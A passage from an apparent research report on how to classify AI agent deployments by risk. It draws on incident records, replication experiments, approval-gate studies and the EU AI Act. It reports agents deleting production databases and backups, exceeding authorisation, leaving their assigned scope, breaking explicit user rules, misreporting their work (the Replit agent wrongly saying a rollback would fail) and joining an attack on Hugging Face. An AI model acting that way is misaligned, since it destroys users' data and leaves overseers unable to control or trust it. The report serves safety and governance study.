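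In *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. Amazon replied that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". An assessor who read only Kiro's default settings would have classified it as an approval-gated agent, like configuration B, but with the engineer's access, its privileges were closer to those of configuration C.

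Amazon disputes that AI caused the outage. It blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The Decoder reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. Amazon also describes the event as extremely limited. It says the outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it.

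Both accounts attribute the outage partly to excessive permissions. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, which supports classifying a deployment by what its credentials allow. But this doesn't show whether Kiro was more likely than the engineer to choose deletion. The outage is evidence that privileges determine how large a loss can be, but not that they make wrong actions more frequent. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for production access, which fits this reading.

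The nine-second database deletion by the coding tool Cursor happened in a similar way. Wang and colleagues report that the agent was doing a routine job on a staging system for the company PocketOS. It used an access token that was issued for managing internet domains but also allowed it to delete production data. The agent deleted the database and every volume-level backup. Scoring that deployment by its task or by the token's stated purpose would have put it in far too low a tier.

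The Kiro case also shows how hard it is for an incident database to record a cause. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the outage to a Kiro malfunction and calls the tool's changes unauthorized. Amazon says a person's configuration mistake caused the outage.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026 over a separate series of outages. Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon responded that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI did not cause it. The company said its systems had let a user's error have a "broader impact than it should have". Researchers who classify such events from news reports have to choose between these accounts or mark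 the cause as uncertain.

### What the records leave out

Incident records are least informative about the dimensions that many tiering schemes use. The Agent Incident Registry has a field for the tools an agent could use, but it is marked "unknown" in all 487 records. Kumar and colleagues could not analyse authority, reversibility or financial loss because the sources contain too little information about them. For 390 records, the sources don't establish whether a safeguard worked or failed.

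Wang and colleagues also found that neither of the two collections they used records how much the agent did after a person was last involved, whether it had to stop at a checkpoint, or whether anyone could undo the result. Reports seldom describe approval requirements, persistence (whether an agent keeps running or retains information between tasks) or background execution consistently enough to code. Without this information, nobody can test whether agents that start on a timer cause more harm than agents that a person starts.

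Even a record that listed an approval gate would not show whether the approver was paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that an agent whose approvals are a formality has more autonomy than its policy states. It suggests checking how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and how well they perform in sampled reviews. Public incident reports rarely contain this kind of information.

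The records also do not include the total number of agents or actions that the incidents came from, so they cannot be used to calculate rates of harm. The registry contains 32 records of harm for fully autonomous agents and two for approval-gated ones. If both groups had carried out the same number of actions, fully autonomous agents would have 16 times as many recorded harms per action, but if fully autonomous agents had carried out 16 times as many actions, the rates would be equal.

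### Could usage data supply the denominator?

Product surveys are of little help in estimating how many agents of each kind are in use. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents in their index could start from an event such as a new email and work without human involvement, but they didn't record how many copies of each agent people run. Some operators may not have good counts either, because 12 of the 30 products offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit.

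The closest available figures come from Anthropic, whose analysis of 998,481 tool calls found apparent human involvement in 73%. In the registry, fully autonomous agents account for 32 of the 81 harmful records, or 40%. If these agents made the other 27% of tool calls, and if the same share held for every provider, they would have about 1.8 times as many recorded harms per call as all other agents. But 73% is an upper bound on human involvement, and if the true share were about 60%, the two rates would be equal.

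Neither result is a usable estimate. The registry covers several years and many vendors, while Anthropic's sample comes from a short period and one provider. Customers' staff may also have reviewed some of the actions later, where Anthropic couldn't see it. The sample gives more weight to long jobs with many tool calls, and Anthropic can't reliably group its customers' calls into sessions, so even the model's supplier can't calculate a failure rate per task.

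Task complexity is also a confounder in the usage data, meaning it could create a misleading link between autonomy and harm. People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Complex tasks probably go wrong more often whoever supervises them, so agents that work alone could have more failures simply because their tasks are harder. Model improvements could have the opposite effect. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

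Agent use is growing fast enough to change incident counts within months. A later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people reports that coding agents are now active in more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as in late 2025. Incidents could double over the same period even if each agent failed no more often than before.

A company could study which dimensions go with harm without counting every agent by running a case-control study, a design that epidemiologists use for rare diseases. For each harmful incident, it would select several similar agent tasks from the same month that caused no harm, and compare their permissions, gates and initiation modes with those of the harmful task. If far more of the harmful tasks had production credentials, that would link privileges to harm. The company would need logs of ordinary tasks as well as failures,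 and would have to match tasks by difficulty.

### A vendor survey on privileges

One survey links privileges to incident rates, but Teleport (2026), which commissioned it, has an interest in the result because it sells access-control and agent-infrastructure products. A market research firm interviewed 205 security leaders for the survey. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* reports that 76% of organisations with over-privileged AI systems had incidents, compared with 17% of those that limited permissions to what each job required. Teleport describes excessive access as the most predictive factor it found.

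The difference is large, but the survey can't show that excessive permissions caused it. Respondents judged their own permissions, and a security team that has just investigated an incident is more likely to know that its permissions were too broad. The survey also compares organisations rather than agents, so a company with 500 AI systems has more chances of an incident than a company with five. Teleport's overall figures include suspected incidents, and it doesn't establish that each one caused harm.

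In the same survey, organisations that were confident in their AI deployments had a 72% incident rate, compared with 33% for the others. Confidence could make people careless, but confident organisations may also use more AI. Differences in usage could also explain part of the gap between organisations with broad and narrow permissions.

### The evidence for each dimension

The ratings below describe how well recorded incidents link each dimension to harm. "Supported" means well-described cases show how the dimension affected the loss, and "suggested" means the pattern fits but has other plausible explanations. The ratings don't measure the size of any effect.

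| Dimension | Rating | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privileges | supported | excessive access made the Kiro and PocketOS losses possible |
| Reversibility | supported | the Antigravity and PocketOS agents destroyed what recovery required |
| Autonomy | suggested | people had less time to intervene, but the harm rate is unknown |
| Connectivity | suggested | attacks account for 44 of the 81 harmful records, with no less-connected group for comparison |
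| Blast radius | suggested | one flaw spread to more than 170 applications, but nobody had scored its potential reach in advance |
| Initiation mode | untested | the records don't consistently state what started the agent |
| Deployment locus | untested | no study compares similar agents running in different places |

Privileges rank above autonomy because, in the cases, removing a specific permission would have prevented the loss. The evidence linking autonomy to harm comes mostly from comparing groups of incidents that also differ in their tasks, their dates and how they came to be published. This is a reason to check an agent's credentials before debating its autonomy level, but autonomy still deserves some weight because the time available to intervene affects whether a dangerous permission leads to a loss.

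## What do experiments show about reach, hazards and human approval?

Incident records describe what went wrong, but not what would have happened in a slightly different deployment. An experiment can test that by changing one feature of the deployment and running the same agent again. Wang, Alam and colleagues did this for 96 reported incidents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), using a system called ROGUE-AI. Their results are mostly about reach. Several other studies from 2026 tested whether people stop an agent's unwanted actions when it asks for their approval.

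### Rebuilding the Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the production database of a business called SaaStr. The user, Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze and told the agent many times to change nothing without permission. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

Reports attributed the incident to a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site. ROGUE-AI treats an incident report as a causal claim with five parts: a task, an environment, a hazard, an action and a harm. Here the task is to fix a bug, and the environment is a code repository under a freeze. The hazard is a set of tests that uses the production database, the action is running the tests, and the harm is the loss of production data.

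The rebuilt version runs offline with invented data. The user reports a broken search feature, and the project's documentation states that testing and production share one database. The test setup recreates a table in that database, so an agent that runs the tests to check its repair wipes 1,206 production records. The matched control is identical except that the tests use a temporary database. Comparing the two versions gives an estimate of what the hazard contributes:

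effect of the hazard = share of runs with harm when it is present − share of runs with harm when it is absent

Before the real runs, a script that acts recklessly must cause the harm in the first version and be unable to cause it in the control. A model from a different company than the builder's then checks that ordinary work on the task leads to the hazard. After the runs, code rather than a model determines whether any data is missing, because agents often misreport what they did.

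Across the five models the team tested, agents wiped the production records in about half of the runs with the shared database and none of the 15 control runs. The models differed a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna did no damage in 60 further runs, so a company that tested only that model could have concluded the shared database was safe.

Running the tests is sensible in both versions, and it is harmful in one only because of what the tests can reach. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence than the Kiro and PocketOS incidents that privileges determine the size of a loss.

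Replit responded mostly by limiting its agent's reach. According to Replit, the agent can no longer modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. Changes to the structure of the development database still carry over to production when the user publishes the app, but Replit flags those that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

### 108 replications

The team confirmed 244 of 253 reports against more detailed sources, often after correcting a number or a date. In 199 cases, an action the agent chose had caused the harm and the team could reproduce the incident without training a model. From these, AI agents built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek each ran three times in each version. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard, depending on the model, and in at most 1% without it.

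These averages cover very different results. In 32 replications, the difference from the control was statistically significant. Another 23 produced some harm but not significantly more than the control, 51 produced none, and two had no control. Wang, Alam and colleagues report reproducing 89% of the replications, but that figure includes 39 of the 51 in which the five models produced no harm. Older or weaker models caused the harm in 23 of those 39, and the other 16 needed changes such as more turns or a missing product detail.

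The Kiro outage is among the incidents that no model reproduced. The reports give the destructive command but little of what led up to it, so the team had to guess the context. Kiro therefore remains a single case without experimental support, though the failure to reproduce it doesn't show that the reports are wrong.

Newer models may cause harm less often. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of runs on the 63 replications it could complete, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same set. But the situation mattered much more than the model. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models explained 2%. This is good evidence for classifying deployments rather than models, at least when models are of similar quality. Some mistakes that all five earlier models avoided, such as a $441,000 cryptocurrency transfer,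 were easy to reproduce with a much weaker model.

### Most of the real harm had no attacker

Of the 199 eligible incidents, 72 caused real-world harm, and 62 of those had no attacker. Only two of the 72 involved prompt injection. By contrast, 88 of 89 demonstrations by security researchers had an attacker. An organisation that designed its tiers around published demonstrations would therefore prepare for attacks rather than for the failures behind most of the harmful incidents.

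The figure of 62 in 72 probably overstates how rare attacks are, because the catalogue counts attack campaigns from threat reports separately and leaves out agents whose owners had malicious aims. The Agent Incident Registry, which has different inclusion rules, found no attacker in a much smaller share of its harmful records.

The table shows the most common causes of real-world harm and, for each cause, the range of harm rates across the five models when the hazard was present. The rates cover all replications with that cause, including those of incidents that were only demonstrations.

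| Cause | Meaning | Incidents with real harm (of 72) | Harm rate in replications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong target | the agent acted on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount | 23 | 17–21% |
| Unchecked authority | it took a high-impact step that a human process would have limited or confirmed | 21 | 29–44% |
| Goal overreach | it left its assigned scope to reach its goal | 10 | 21–45% |
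| Instruction disregard | it broke an explicit rule from its user or owner | 7 | 0–30% |

Wrong targets and unchecked authority together account for 44 of the 72 incidents. In both categories, the agent had more permissions than the job required, or nothing limited how it used them. Like the PocketOS deletion, these incidents are a reason to score an agent's privileges and blast radius by everything its credentials can reach.

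In ROGUE-AI, the hazard was either present or absent and each run either caused the harm or didn't, so the paper doesn't test whether a blast radius score of 3 is worse than a 2. The experiments also didn't vary autonomy levels. In the main runs, every agent used the same program and started from a given task, with no person approving its steps. The results therefore can't show whether an L5 agent does more damage than an L3 agent, or whether starting from a timer matters.

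In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation found a shared message board that nobody had assigned to them, and about 700 of them later joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. In one replication, a team rebuilt only the first step of this incident. It gave 35 agents a task they could not finish without a missing key, and a configuration file that listed the board. Eleven posted requests for help. When the same line listed a read-only mirror instead, no agent posted, although the board was still running. Both groups had the same connections, and only the configuration file differed. An assessor who relied on that file would have missed the board in the second case.

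### Agents that don't recognise the hazard

An L4 agent asks for approval at the right moment only if it recognises the danger. In 64 of 164 harmful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent had already read output that showed the hazard, but in none of those 64 did it name the hazard in its own text before acting.

Warning agents about a hazard while they worked reduced harm. On replications that each model had repeatedly failed, the team added a note after every tool output stating the hazard and its consequence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in 1 of 40 runs, and the other models in at most 62%. With a neutral note of the same length, the rates stayed between 83% and 98%. Repeating the user's rule left them at 67% to 80%, so a line such as "do not touch production" is weak grounds for placing an agent in a lower tier. However, someone has to know about the hazard to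 write the warning, and someone who knew about a shared database could separate it instead.

Agents that consult their users seem to exceed their authorisation less often. In the benchmark *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents exceeded it in 13.9% of runs in which they consulted the user and in 21.7% of runs in which they did not. This association may not be causal, since agents may ask more often on tasks where the limits are obvious.

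### A simulated approver and real ones

Wang, Alam and colleagues also tested safeguards, including approval by a simulated user. None of the 135 runs with simulated-user approval caused harm. Harm occurred in 26 of 730 runs with checks built into the tools, such as spending caps and restricted credentials, and in 26 of 198 runs with instructions and warning labels for the model. The safeguards covered different sets of replications, so these figures are not a fair ranking.

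GPT-5.6-luna finished a smaller share of tasks when it needed confirmation (7 of 27, or 26%) than without a safeguard (94 of 234, or 40%). The other four models finished a larger share with confirmation than without.

The perfect safety record depends on a simulated user that approves only actions the task asked for. An employee might get tired or approve an unrequested action because it sounds useful, so the result doesn't show how well the gate would work with a human approver.

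Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied real approvers. In August 2026, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, calendar tasks and an airport trip. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary and seven went beyond what the user had requested. Each participant used one of three designs:

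- With approval of each action, 34 people allowed or denied all 18.
- With model review, a model let eight actions through and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. There were 44 people in this group.
- With standing rules, 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

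Standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than approval of each action did, even though they should in principle be the firmest protection, because people set them before the agent proposes anything tempting. They also blocked 14.5 points fewer than model review, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They then approved most of what they saw. The table shows the share of participants who approved each excessive action when it appeared.

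| Action beyond the request | Approval of each action | Model review | Standing rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
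| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Not every approval was a mistake, since a traveller may be happy for the assistant to call the airport unasked. Excluding these calls, the overall rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, so about a third of the excessive actions still passed the strictest design.

Another limit of the study is that participants had nothing real at stake. Those in the standing-rules group also saw only the actions their own rules sent to them, so approval rates aren't directly comparable across groups. Yan added people to that group after random assignment had ended, although the blocking results were similar without them. Participants felt equally in control under all three designs, so an organisation can't judge a gate by asking users whether they feel in control.

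The results of ROGUE-AI and the permission study conflict less than they appear to, because the simulated user in ROGUE-AI checked whether the task had asked for the action, which the people in the permission study failed to do. Nobody has yet tested real people on the ROGUE-AI replications. They would probably do badly in the Replit case, because they would be asked to approve a routine command to run the tests.

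### Why people approve harmful actions

Approval prompts often don't contain the information an approver needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Approving a request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products show only the raw command on a single line.

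People approve fewer unsafe requests when the approval prompt gives them more context. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 960 approval decisions. Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless by themselves. For example, an agent might ask to send an approved recipient a file that it had built from data the user said must not be sent out. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55% of unsafe requests. Adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps reduced this to 33%. Organising the same evidence around the consequence of the action reduced it to 24%, though this further improvement could be due to chance.

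Better prompts also take longer to review. The median decision time rose from 16 seconds with the conventional prompt to 33 with the organised evidence. At that rate, reviewing the coding agent's 3,000 actions a month would take about 28 hours instead of 14. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which probably kept people alert, whereas a real approver might see one dangerous request in a thousand.

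Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that replaced one ordinary approval prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, which Anthropic was about to make the default in place of these prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands.

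Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the testers were not protecting their own work. But even if real developers were three times as careful as the testers, they would miss more than half of the dangerous commands. A second comparison is even weaker evidence, since users may well choose different modes for different kinds of work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

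Field data also suggests that scrutiny declines with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of their reviews to the latest. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The study didn't measure the quality of the agents' code, so some of the extra approvals may have been reasonable responses to better code.

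People appear to judge plans more critically than single steps. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Many of those rejections are probably about style or approach rather than safety, but they still suggest that people would pay more attention to a few well-chosen approval requests than to hundreds of routine ones.

### What this does to tiers that count a gate as low autonomy

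The experiments show that the effect of human approval depends heavily on who approves and what they see. Many schemes nevertheless give an agent a low autonomy score if a person approves its actions, which treats approval as a fixed property of the design.

The earlier calculation for Configuration C, the overnight coding agent, assumed ten wrong actions a month, an average loss of $5,000 and a gate that lets one in ten through. The next table replaces that last assumption with rates from the experiments. The participants in those experiments were doing other tasks, so the amounts show only how sensitive the result is to that rate.

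| Gate on configuration C | Wrong actions approved | Expected harm a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier assumption | 10% | $5,000 |
| Evidence organised around the consequence (Hossain and colleagues) | 24% | $12,000 |
| Approval of each action (Yan) | 40% | $20,000 |
| Conventional prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | 55% | $27,500 |
| Paid testers with one dangerous prompt (Anthropic) | 86% | $43,000 |
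| No gate | 90% unstopped | $45,000 |

Under *Recursive Governance*, requiring approval for every action would lower configuration C's score from 22.4 to 10.4 and move it from the middle tier to the bottom one. If its approvers performed like Anthropic's testers, expected harm would fall by 4%. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's product rule, a gate can cut the score by two-thirds, which is about right if the gate stops two-thirds of wrong actions. Approval of each action in the permission study stopped close to that share, but Anthropic's testers stopped a much smaller share.

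A better method is to set the tier as if the approval gate did not exist, and then allow a reduction only for the share of bad requests that approvers stop in tests. An untested gate would not lower the tier. The assessor also needs to know whether the gate is switched on. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed.

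### Giving an agent permissions for one task at a time

Removing a permission restricts an agent whether or not anyone is paying attention. But an agent with many jobs needs many permissions, even if it uses only a few at a time. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a way to grant permissions separately for each task. The September study used 600 invented office tasks from six departments of a fictional company, with each task labelled with which of 15 permissions it needed.

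The system filters permissions in three steps. First, a fixed ceiling removes permissions that the department never needs. A small language model then reads the task description and predicts which of the remaining permissions the task requires. Finally, a set of rules forbids risky combinations, such as reading a database and sending web requests, except in departments whose work requires both.

Each permission counts for 1, 2 or 3 points according to its risk, and all 15 together are worth 31. On 100 tasks that the model had not seen in training, the department ceiling removed 27.9% of these points on average, and the ceiling and the model together removed 84.4%. This left the agent with about 4.9 points per task, of which only about 0.5 were unnecessary. The rules on combinations removed no further points.

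These percentages overstate the benefit because they also count permissions that the system should have left in place, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. With the ceiling and the model together, 23% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed, so the agent would have to request it or fail. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system must keep this share below 10% and reach a set level of precision, and no version met both conditions. When Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the model, fewer tasks (11%) lost a permission they needed, but the system granted more unnecessary permissions.

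The study measured exposure rather than harm, since all the tasks were legitimate and no agent carried them out. An attacker who could change the task description might get the model to grant too much. If the model failed completely, the rules on combinations would remove 11.5% to 13.6% of the points in three departments, where they would also block 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks. They would remove no points in the other three departments.

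This approach is attractive for classification because an agent could have a different tier for each task, as Dayos arranged by hand for its IT tickets. But a list of permission types doesn't protect against wrong targets, the most common cause of real harm in the ROGUE-AI catalogue. A coding agent needs database access to run tests, and a permission for "databases" would include the production database. Noyan recommends finer categories, such as separate permissions for sensitive and ordinary data. Separate permissions for each database would have prevented the Replit deletion.

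Agents can also do too much with permissions they need. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described agents that stayed inside the allowed workspace but did more than they were asked. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) tested groups of agents that competed for shared resources and could technically interfere with one another's work. A stricter limit, software that confined each agent to its own assignment, blocked the interference and prevented most of the harm when the task was winnable. Some harm remained because an agent could still put another at a disadvantage by misreporting the state of its own task, which it was allowed to report.

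## How do laws and regulators classify agents now?

Most of the schemes described so far are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is binding and covers agents along with other AI systems. The Act classifies a system mainly by the use its provider intends, so an agent's autonomy and privileges have little effect on its class. China and Singapore published documents specifically about agents in 2026, but neither imposes legal duties by itself.

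### Classification by intended use

The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It sets extensive requirements for "high-risk" systems and transparency requirements for some others, such as chatbots, and leaves the rest largely unregulated. Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. Providers must manage the system's risks, document how it works, make human oversight possible and ensure that it is accurate and secure. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have fewer duties.

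The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two routes into the high-risk class under Article 6 of the AI Act. One covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the law requires a third party to assess that product. The other covers systems intended for a use listed in Annex III, which has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

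The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A use outside that purpose doesn't affect the classification, even if the provider could have foreseen it.

"Agent" is not a legal category in the EU AI Act. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, describe this as a deliberate choice to regulate systems rather than their architecture. The Act's definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy", but that phrase only helps determine whether the Act applies. Autonomy matters more after a system has been classified, because a draft technical standard would have providers of high-risk systems consider it when they assess risks.

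### A hiring agent and an overnight coding agent

Suppose a hiring agent reads CVs, compares them with the job requirements and gives a recruiter a ranked list. It cannot send an email or change a file. The table compares it with configuration C, the coding agent that runs overnight with production credentials. For the *Recursive Governance* formula, we assume the hiring agent has an impact of 3, an autonomy of 1 and one tool for reading internal data.

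| | Hiring agent | Overnight coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it can change | nothing | live customer data |
| When a person is involved | before any decision | the next morning |
| Huang's score (1 to 9) | 1 | 9 |
| *Recursive Governance* score (up to 38) | 2.0 | 22.4 |
| Class under the AI Act | high-risk | normally not high-risk |

The Act reverses the order of the two scores because employment is an Annex III area and ordinary software work isn't. In Nannini and colleagues' list of common agents, recruitment agents are high-risk, while coding agents are subject to transparency duties and, in some cases, the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. The list also classes agents that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but triggering invoice payments doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk.

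Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that don't materially influence decisions, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task. An agent that only converted CVs to a standard format might be exempt. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that the exemption doesn't cover profiling, which broadly means automatically evaluating someone using their personal data. The hiring agent profiles applicants when it ranks them, so it remains high-risk.

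The overnight agent could also become high-risk if it were used in a different sector. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that Annex III covers safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating or electricity supply. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a system can count as a safety component because of its purpose or the consequences of its failure. An agent that adjusts pumps for a water company could therefore be high-risk, even if it had far fewer permissions than an agent that runs a retailer's servers.

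Requiring human approval doesn't lower a system's class under the draft guidelines. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to classification because it doesn't change what the system is for. Human oversight is instead one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. Under *Recursive Governance*, by contrast, human approval can lower an agent's tier even if the approver is careless.

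The Act doesn't distinguish between the coding agent's three configurations. Moving the agent from a sandbox to production doesn't change its intended purpose, so it normally stays in the same class, even though the possible loss grows from an afternoon of a developer's work to every customer's data.

### General-purpose agents

Many agents have no single purpose. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reports that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. This applies particularly when the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

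A provider that excludes a use has to do so clearly and consistently across its instructions, contracts, usage policy, sales materials and technical documentation. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote the excluded use. For example, a vendor could not rule out hiring in its terms and then advertise the agent with a video of it sorting CVs.

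Suppose two vendors sell the same agent. One consistently describes it as a tool for writing and running software, and rules out every use listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act. The other advertises it as an assistant for any kind of office work. If customers give both agents the same production credentials, both can delete the same database, but only the second is classified as high-risk. It keeps that classification even in a sandbox, where it can do hardly any damage.

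The rule makes sense for hiring, because a vendor that invites employers to use its agent for everything should expect some to rank applicants with it. It is much less useful for deciding which agents need close supervision. If most vendors keep their broad advertising, the high-risk class could become as crowded as the top tier of ARC. If most add consistent exclusions, the class could lose nearly all general-purpose agents, including those with extensive privileges.

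The guidelines treat a configuration of several agents as one system if each part's output influences the decision, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high-risk under EU AI Act* (2026). For example, a company could not treat an agent that gathers information about applicants as separate from the system that uses that information to rank them.

### When a customer changes the purpose

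A customer can make an agent high-risk by using it for something the vendor ruled out. Suppose an employer connects a vendor's software agent to a folder of CVs and has it rank the applicants, a use the vendor prohibits. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk can take on the provider's duties. The employer would then be responsible for the risk management and technical documentation normally required of the vendor.

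DLA Piper writes that the user, not the general-purpose provider, defines the intended purpose. That is hard to reconcile with the EU AI Act, which defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends. Article 25 leads to a similar result when a customer changes the purpose. Under the draft guidelines, however, the vendor of an agent advertised for all uses would already be the provider of a high-risk system.

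The EU amended Article 25 in 2026. As *Regulating AI Agents* explains, the original provider must now help a customer who becomes the new provider. It must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system into a high-risk one.

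A consistent exclusion therefore keeps the agent out of the high-risk class and removes the vendor's duty to cooperate. An employer that ignores the exclusion becomes responsible for a system it did not build, without a right to the information it needs. This may deter a company with a legal department, but a small employer may not realise that connecting a folder has made it a provider.

### A draft, with duties that start in December 2027

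The Commission's classification guidelines were still a draft in early December 2026. The Commission had planned to publish them by 2 February 2026. Its consultation on the May draft closed on 23 July, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a vendor's guide, reports that the Commission intended to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy expects market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, to use them as a starting point, so a company that disagrees with them will need to document its reasons.

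The high-risk duties don't apply yet either. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the Council of the EU approved on 29 June 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management.

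An employer can therefore use the hiring agent today without meeting the Act's high-risk duties, but other laws still apply, including data protection rules on automated decisions. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025 and most of its other rules since August 2026.

### The separate classification of models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which it classifies by capability. The provider of a model with systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious large-scale harm, has extra duties whether customers use the model in a sandbox or in production. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose this risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

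Autonomy has a clearer role in these rules. A voluntary code of practice for model providers lists acting autonomously, planning over long periods and evading human oversight among the sources of systemic risk. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the code also requires providers to test how a model behaves inside a larger system with tools. But providers cannot foresee every set of tools and permissions that customers will give an agent, so these tests cannot replace classifying deployments.

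The rules for models are already affecting how the EU responds to agent incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. A company that only deploys an agent with dangerous credentials faces no comparable questions under the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest, and may not face them even then if its use isn't on the high-risk list.

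### Do agents have an intended purpose?

Faroldi (2026) argues in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* that the Act's method fails for agents because it treats them as products. Conventional risk assessment depends on a stable purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses, and harms whose probability and severity somebody can estimate.

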